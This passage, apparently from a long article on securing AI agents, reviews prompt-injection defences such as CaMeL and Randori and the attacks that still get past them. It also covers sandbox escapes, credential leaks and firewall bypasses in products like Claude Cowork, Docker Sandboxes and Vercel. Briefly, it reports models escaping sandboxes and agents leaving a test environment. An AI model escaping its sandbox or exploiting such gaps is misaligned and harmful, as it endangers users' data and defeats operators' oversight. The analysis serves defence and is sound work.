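    reply = quarantined_model("Draft an answer", text)
    send_email(to=ticket.customer, body=reply)

The privileged model writes these lines before the converter opens the PDF. The injected instruction can change the wording of `reply`, but it can't add a line that looks up the customer list. KNOX also plans before the agent reads outside text, but it fixes every argument in advance. A CaMeL program can use a variable for text that doesn't exist yet, so the agent can still write a reply that depends on the PDF.

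Attackers may also try to change the data that a legitimate call uses. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send the customer list to the colleague named in a PDF. The program has to take the address from the PDF, where an attacker can put a different one. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything the program computes from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, such as

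    allow send_email(to, body) only if to ∈ Readers(body)

If a label says that only staff may read the customer list, CaMeL's interpreter blocks sending the list to an outside address. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, though not in Hardy's sense.

CaMeL can be more precise than ChainCaps because its interpreter tracks each value through the program. Reading the customer list doesn't restrict an email that doesn't use the list.

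### What CaMeL's policies cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while maintaining comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later tests showed a much larger drop in performance once the policies were switched on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, Randori, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each.

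| System | Model | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The attack totals differ because some CaMeL runs didn't finish. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more, but CaMeL's rate fell sharply with both models. Garby and colleagues also cite another team's test, in which CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies on.

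Planning in advance stops many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings, the attack needs a tool call or file access that the task's program would never contain. In the other 47, the program may already contain everything the attack needs. This is often true of a support desk that answers by email, because its program includes a call to send email.

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which makes them a weak test of defences that depend on a model's judgement. This matters less for CaMeL's planner, which never reads the injected text and so can't be influenced by its wording.

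Garby and colleagues attribute the lost tasks to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible. For example, the account number and amount for a bill come from a file that a stranger may have written, so a policy that accepts payment details only from trusted sources blocks the payment. At the support desk, a similar policy would stop the agent from changing a delivery address based on instructions in a PDF.

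The planner must also know the format of each tool's output in advance, since it writes the program before seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to the tool descriptions. Even so, on tasks that several agents complete together, CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

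### What can still get past CaMeL

Injected text can still cause harm when the user asks the agent to do what a document says. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which its designers consider outside their threat model. Labels marking the payment details as coming from an untrusted file can't show whether the bill is genuine.

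The planner can also give untrusted text too much control. One banking task asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any tool calls the file named, so the attacker's text again determined the agent's actions.

Even when the program is sound, injected text can make a reply false or misleading. If the program branches on outside data, the text can also influence which branch it takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can choose only among actions the planner has already written, but those might include issuing a refund.

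The labels themselves have gaps. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is high, the variable reveals something about the balance whether or not it changes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the change happens. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that retries failed programs. An attacker could learn a little from each blocked attempt and eventually recover the whole secret.

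Nikolaou and colleagues identify another limit of CaMeL, which is that it checks one call at a time. Its policies therefore can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. CaMeL may also detect a violation only after earlier calls have taken effect. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before running any of it.

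### Randori and multi-CaMeL

Randori uses the same separation between planning and reading, but Garby and colleagues proved properties of its interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted results must have the same probabilities, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. A similar rule protects secrets. The proof covers every program the model might write, as long as the program makes no exceptions to these rules.

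Randori avoids CaMeL's unsafe retry loop by letting the model test and repair its program in an artificial environment before the program runs on real data. The model can also write exceptions, called endorsements, into its program, for instance to allow payment details from a particular file, but it must write them before reading anything untrusted.

Part of Randori's higher completion rate comes from endorsements, which permit some risky actions that a stricter system would refuse. Without them, MiMo-v2.5 completed 54.2 per cent of the tasks instead of 64.6. But endorsements also made both successful attacks possible, and a careless planner could permit too many risky actions.

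Multi-CaMeL deals with agents that call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent never showed the database text to its own planner, but it included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

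In multi-CaMeL, an agent sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate on multi-agent tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The support desk would need this protection if its email plugin had its own model that took requests in plain language.

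### Why each plugin still needs a sandbox

Like ChainCaps and PORTICO, CaMeL checks only the calls that pass through it, so it can't stop a hijacked converter that runs with the user's permissions from sending out the customer list directly. If the converter runs in a sandbox with no file or network access, the attacker can do little more than return false text, which CaMeL already treats as untrusted.

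Hijacking the converter could also make prompt injection more effective. An attacker who can only supply a PDF has to choose the injected wording in advance. Code running in a converter with network access could report the result of each attempt and fetch new wording, giving the attacker the feedback that adaptive attacks use. If the same process handled later PDFs, the code could also insert instructions into other customers' documents. Blocking the network and starting a fresh converter for each PDF would prevent both.

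*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents CaMeL and sandboxing as complementary. CaMeL checks where the data in an email came from, so it can block a leak that a sandbox with access to the mail server would allow. Wu and colleagues say one benefit of IsolateGPT is that a compromised plugin stays confined to its own spoke.

Checks on tool calls also assume that the plugin will behave as described. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail without any attack on the model. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify who can see it, version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. An operator who rolls back to 1.3 while a call is waiting for approval could therefore expose private code, even though the call hasn't changed. Kim and Kang's remedy ties each call to the version whose description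 the model read, or to a replacement that has been checked for the same effects.

A hostile plugin could exploit the same assumption deliberately. For example, the support desk's email plugin could send an approved reply to the customer and a copy to the plugin's developer through the same mail server. CaMeL would have been right to approve the original call, and the sandbox would have allowed the connection. To stop the copy, the operator would need a check outside the plugin on the messages it actually sends.

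## How do files, networks and credentials granted to a sandbox undo it?

The support desk's email plugin could send its developer a copy of a reply without escaping the sandbox, because the operator has to let it use the mail server. Most useful sandboxes grant similar access to certain folders, network destinations or accounts. In 2026, researchers found several agent products in which the isolation largely worked but one of these grants exposed what the isolation was meant to protect.

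### A virtual machine with the whole disk inside

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. On a Mac, its desktop app runs as the logged-in user, while the agent works inside a Linux virtual machine. The agent is supposed to see only the folder the user connects. Each session also runs under a temporary account with few rights, and a filter restricts its system calls.

In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw in Cowork that it named SharedRoot. The Hacker News reports that Cowork mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine, with write access. Only the virtual machine's administrator account could see this mount, so restricting the agent to one folder depended on the virtual machine's kernel keeping it out of that account. The kernel had a recently disclosed flaw that let an ordinary account become administrator. In the researchers' test,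 the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt appearing. Anything the user could open was exposed, including private keys and cloud credentials.

The hypervisor protected the host's memory throughout, as designed. But the mount had made the guest's kernel part of the trusted computing base for the user's files, so Cowork protected those files about as well as a container would.

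Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been running local Cowork sessions on Macs. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. The latest version runs the agent in the cloud by default, but anyone who chooses to run it locally is still exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes users as exposed "before the issue was addressed", which is accurate only for those who moved to the cloud.

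Accomplish AI suggested hardening the guest, for instance by tightening the system-call filter and preventing the kernel from loading rarely used modules on demand. Oren Yomtov, the company's principal security researcher, argues that patching this one flaw would achieve little, because similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of Linux and a guest will probably always be one fix behind. The company also suggested sharing only the folders the user connected, or at least making the mount read-only. Sharing only those folders is much better, since a read-only mount would still let an attacker copy the user's private keys.

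Another company, Armadin, had already reported a different set of flaws in the Windows version. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), these let an attacker run commands as administrator inside the sandbox, escape its isolation layer and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied four days after the report that this did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection is fair if the threat is a malicious document that only the agent reads, but weaker if the user has also installed an ordinary local MCP server, whose code runs on the host. It doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which began inside the virtual machine.

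An escape can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic's engineers plan for harmful actions that nobody requested, and the company reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox.

### Files that the host runs later

Sharing even one folder with a sandbox can be dangerous if programs on the host trust the folder's contents. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven flaws that their company, Pillar Security, found in the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, so it didn't need to break the sandbox itself.

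Some files in a software project tell an editor which copy of Python to use, which tasks to start when someone opens the folder, or which commands to run before saving a change. Editors act on these files automatically and with the user's full rights, because developers used to write them themselves or get them from colleagues. A sandboxed coding agent needs write access to the project. If it can also write to these files, injected text can make it add instructions for an unsandboxed program to carry out.

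| Product | Cause of the flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a Python interpreter that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's settings only when they were in a folder with the usual name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
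| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from a file that the agent could write | Accepted as valid, then downgraded |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything its authors had not thought to forbid | Accepted as valid, then downgraded |
| Codex CLI | The tool approved a Git command by its name and ignored its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control service on the host | Listed as fixed, with one advisory |

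The first four involve files that the host runs later. The last involves Docker's control service, which already had wide powers over the machine. An agent that can send requests to this service can get it to do things the sandbox forbids the agent to do, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

Google downgraded its two reports because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. The victim would have to fall for a trick or trust a repository that contained injected instructions. Developers routinely open other people's repositories, and a coding agent reads whatever is in them, so this condition is easier to meet than it sounds.

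Pillar sells a product that monitors for this kind of handoff between an agent and the host, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The vendors' fixes are good evidence that most of the flaws were real, but Pillar's forecast that there will be "thousands more" deserves more caution. Other researchers now have a reason to look for more flaws, because the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents.

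Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking the user before the agent changes a file that can start a program. A more thorough remedy is to give the agent its own copy of the project. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, offers this as an option but shares the live project folder by default. *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that Docker's security documentation warns that changes made to Git hooks and build scripts inside the sandbox therefore remain on the host. Hooks are commands that Git runs automatically at certain points, and changes to them don't appear in Git's usual list of changes. With a separate copy, the developer chooses what to bring back, although a malicious build script will still run with the developer's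 rights if they accept it without reading it.

Docker also warns about skills, which supported agents in different sandboxes share through one writable store unless the user turns sharing off. A skill altered in one sandbox becomes input to agents in the others. An attacker who compromised a low-risk agent could use the store to influence an agent with access to private data, without reaching the host.

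The support desk's PDF converter avoids these problems as long as it returns its text directly to the runtime. If it saved files into a folder that other programs watched, the operator would need to know what each of those programs did with them.

### A key sent to the wrong address

Docker Sandboxes handles credentials, such as the API key for a paid service, much as Airlock does. The real key stays outside the microVM, and a proxy on the host adds it to the agent's requests.

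This works only if the proxy sends the key to the right place. Developers can extend Docker Sandboxes with kits, which are packages that configure an agent and may come from third parties. According to Docker's documentation, supplying a credential and approving its use are separate steps. The approval, called a binding, records which domains a kit may use the credential with.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy didn't enforce the whole record. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker stored the approved domains but on later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service:

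    needed:   approved(service) AND approved(destination)
    checked:  approved(service)

Suppose a developer approves a kit that sends an Anthropic key to Anthropic. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, later publishes an update that names a different server. The developer has already approved Anthropic as a service, so the proxy adds the real key and sends it to the new server without requesting new approval. The log shows an ordinary permitted connection and doesn't show that the proxy added a key.

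The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 built-in services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to PCQuest, Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker could use a stolen AI key to run up charges, or a stolen GitHub token to read private source code if the token's permissions allowed it.

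Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. The proxy now checks the destination against those the developer approved, separately for API keys and for sign-ins through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without its password. Docker treats a binding with no approved destination as missing. PCQuest advises users to upgrade, review their kits' permissions and replace any keys that may have leaked. Because the old logs don't show when the proxy added a key, anyone who used third-party kits with versions 0.43.0 to 0.54.1 would be wise to replace the keys even if the logs look normal.

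Docker had been tightening related checks throughout November. According to its release notes, version 0.51.0 stopped inserting custom secrets that had no listed destination. Version 0.54.0 strengthened the digests, or fingerprints, of the services in a kit's permissions, and Docker warned users that they might have to confirm existing permissions again. The same two versions also addressed changes to files after approval. One stopped a copying command from following links in a shared folder to other parts of the host, and the other refuses to mount a saved folder at startup if its path now leads somewhere else.

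A path or product name can point to something new after the user has approved it. Since version 0.51.0, for example, the name of each built-in Docker agent refers to the latest kit published under that name. This makes updates convenient, but the contents can change without the name changing. A permission tied to a name therefore requires checking what the name currently refers to.

### Credentials inside the sandbox

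Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs code in Firecracker microVMs. An operator can attach a role to the interpreter, which gives the code temporary credentials for other Amazon services.

BeyondTrust, a security company, found that a crafted package name could make AgentCore's Python library run commands inside the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the library checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. The researchers used the flaw to read the role's credentials. Amazon replaced the list with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too, and Amazon issued a second fix in version 1.18.1.

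Firecracker's isolation held throughout. An attack also needed a vulnerable version of the library, a role attached to the sandbox, and a way for the attacker to influence the package name. The last condition is easy to meet if an agent installs packages named in a stranger's repository. Amazon advises customers not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the library.

Better checks on package names are worth having, but a code interpreter is meant to run code that nobody has reviewed. Even if package installation has no flaw, an attacker who steers the model may be able to make it write code that reads the credentials. BeyondTrust's more useful advice is therefore to attach no role if the code doesn't need Amazon's services, and otherwise to give the role as few permissions as possible.

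Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. @IT gives the example of SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to servers and code repositories. Docker Sandboxes leaves the key file on the host but lets code inside the sandbox ask the host to sign in with it. A hijacked plugin can therefore sign in as the developer for as long as the sandbox runs, within the limits of the network policy.

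### The trouble with approved destinations

Network filters are supposed to set those limits. Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox that also runs code in microVMs. Its firewall is on the host, where code in the microVM can't change it. Writing for the company in August, Tuttle (2026) argued in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a way around the network policy can amount to an escape even if the virtual machine works perfectly. Code that can send private data to an outside server may have no reason to attack the host.

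Vercel's documentation page *Sandbox firewall* explains how the filter works. When a program opens an encrypted web connection, it first sends the name of the server, normally unencrypted. The firewall checks this name against the operator's list. If the name is listed, the firewall passes the connection through without decrypting it.

The firewall can therefore read the stated destination but not the request. Vercel warns that a program can state an approved name and then ask for a different site inside the encrypted connection. If both sites share infrastructure and the provider accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site the operator never approved. An operator can prevent this by setting a rule for the firewall to decrypt traffic to a particular domain and inspect or rewrite each request, but this protects only domains with such a rule.

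Several other settings are easy to misread. Vercel's default policy allows all connections, so an operator who sets no policy gets no protection from data leaks. If a rule adds a credential to certain requests, other requests to the same domain still go through without it unless another rule rejects them. A policy that lists only permitted address ranges still allows lookups through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, so a program can leak data by hiding it in the names it looks up.

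According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes applied its list of approved destinations to web traffic but not to DNS lookups. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity. It would matter most to an operator who had approved very few destinations and believed that data could not go anywhere else.

In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a gap in Vercel's filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the technique exploited the way servers handle digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. A specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact the attacker's server and pass information to it. The sandbox itself connected only to the approved server, so the firewall detected nothing wrong, and no list of destinations would have revealed the gap.

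AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the gap but couldn't rule it out. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because the fix wasn't yet clear. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. The delay is understandable because the forbidden connection starts on a server that may belong to someone else. Cutting off the network completely would close this route, because the sandbox couldn't reach any server that might relay data. Vercel's strictest setting does this and also blocks DNS.

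In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment through a vulnerable package proxy that its network policy permitted, according to GitLab (2026). Two months earlier, Tuttle had warned that sandbox designers might overlook paths such as a trusted package service that becomes a relay.

An approved destination is safe only if the operator knows what it will do with the data. Many services forward messages, fetch web addresses or store files for anyone with an account. The support desk's mail server relays messages to strangers, so limiting the email plugin to that server barely restricts where the data can end up.

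If a plugin needs the network only to install its components, Tuttle suggests allowing the connections it needs during setup and removing them before any untrusted code runs. The plugin then has no network access when it receives the first customer's PDF.

### Who writes the permissions?

In some products, the model could change the rules that were supposed to restrain it. OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent, let the model choose for each command whether to use the sandbox. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42074* explains that the default settings also allowed commands to run outside the sandbox. Injected text could therefore lead the model to turn off the sandbox and run any command on the host. The developers fixed this in version 0.5.1.

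OpenClaw's Docker sandbox had a related flaw. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-27002*, OpenClaw didn't adequately check the sandbox's configuration, so someone who could influence it might add host folders or host networking. Code in a container started with those settings can use them without having to escape. Both flaws come from the same kind of design error, which let the party being restricted change its own permissions.

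Many users write their own lists of commands that the agent may or may not run. The ShellSieve researchers examined 1,709 denylists, which name forbidden commands, and found that each class of bypass defeated between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them. As with restricted Python, the author of a denylist has to think of every route to a forbidden action.

Allowlists, which name the permitted commands, are stronger, but OX Security and Pillar bypassed the ones in Flowise and Codex by using permitted commands in harmful ways. In Cursor, some commands built into the shell ran without approval (CVE-2026-22708). An attacker could use injected text to run them and change settings that other programs read. A harmless-looking command would then start the attacker's code once the user approved it. Pillar reported this in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in January 2026. Cursor now describes its allowlist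 as a best effort that attackers may bypass.

Pillar concluded that the industry should abandon command allowlists and let agents run commands freely, but only in isolated environments. Docker agrees, and says in its documentation that its agents run without approval prompts because the sandbox is the safety boundary. This is sensible for commands whose effects stay inside the sandbox. But the credential flaw in Docker's product shows that some actions, such as sending a key to a new server, still need the user's approval.

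A sandbox's rules may also not cover a plugin at all. IronClaw, an OpenClaw-type agent, runs its direct tools in Wasm but not the tools it reaches through MCP. If the support desk used IronClaw, the same PDF converter could be tightly confined as a direct tool but run outside the Wasm sandbox as an MCP server. The author of a hostile plugin would choose to offer it as an MCP server. An operator who knows about this gap can close it for local MCP servers by putting each one in a container or microVM. A remote server runs outside the operator's sandbox, so the only protection is to limit what the agent sends to it.

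### Working out permissions from the plugin itself

Few users know which files and network connections a third-party plugin needs, so researchers have tried to infer this from the plugin's code or behaviour.

*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentBound, a permission system for MCP servers modelled on Android's. Each server gets a manifest that lists what it may access, and a separate program enforces the list while the server runs. The researchers generated manifests automatically from the source code of 296 popular servers, and the generated permissions were 80.9 per cent accurate. AgentBound also blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers, with negligible overhead.

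A manifest can mistakenly list too few permissions or too many. If it leaves out one that the plugin needs, the plugin fails and the user soon notices. If it includes one that the plugin doesn't need, everything appears to work, but an attacker who hijacks the plugin can use the extra access. The overall accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors, although the second is much worse for security.

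Generated permissions suit an honest plugin that might be hijacked. If the PDF converter's source code never opens a network connection, its manifest will omit network access, and an attacker can't gain it with a malformed PDF. A hostile author can defeat the method by writing the theft into the source code. If the converter includes a function that uploads each document to its developer, the analysis will correctly find that the program needs the network, and the manifest will grant access. Someone still has to ask why a PDF converter needs to send anything. The installed program must also match the analysed source code, or the manifest will describe a different program.

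Updates are easier to handle if the old manifest stays in force. If version 2 of the converter tries to use the network, the enforcement program blocks it until the operator approves a new manifest. Automatically generating and accepting a new manifest with each update would remove this protection and repeat the mistake in Docker Sandboxes, where a changed kit could choose a new destination under an old approval.

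Haven combines code analysis with fine-grained sandboxes. Unlike a scanner that only issues a verdict, it still restricts a plugin that deceives the analysis. Limits based on the plugin's purpose would stop the converter from uploading documents, however well the author had hidden the upload function, but limits based only on what the code appears to need could permit the upload, as they could in AgentBound. Each new version needs a new analysis, and the old limits should apply until someone has reviewed the result.

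MCP-SandboxScan runs a tool in Wasm, gives it files and settings, and then looks for pieces of that material in the tool's output. If a secret from the test environment turns up in text meant for the model, the report shows where it came from. If the tool tries to open a file outside its permitted folder, the failed attempt also counts as evidence. Three case studies show that the method can work, but they are far too few to estimate how many dangerous tools it would miss.

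Running a tool can reveal behaviour that is hard to find in its source code, such as instructions it downloads later. But a test covers only what the tool does during that run. A hostile author could make the converter behave well until a certain date, or until it receives a PDF containing a particular phrase. The converter could also encode a stolen secret before returning it, so that searching the output for the secret's text finds nothing. Each new version would need its own test.

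The tool must also be able to run in Wasm, which is easy for a simple converter and much harder for a plugin that starts other programs or relies on unusual system features. An operator who gets the converter running in Wasm can also keep it there permanently instead of releasing it after the test. A secret upload function would then have no network to use, even if it stayed dormant during testing.
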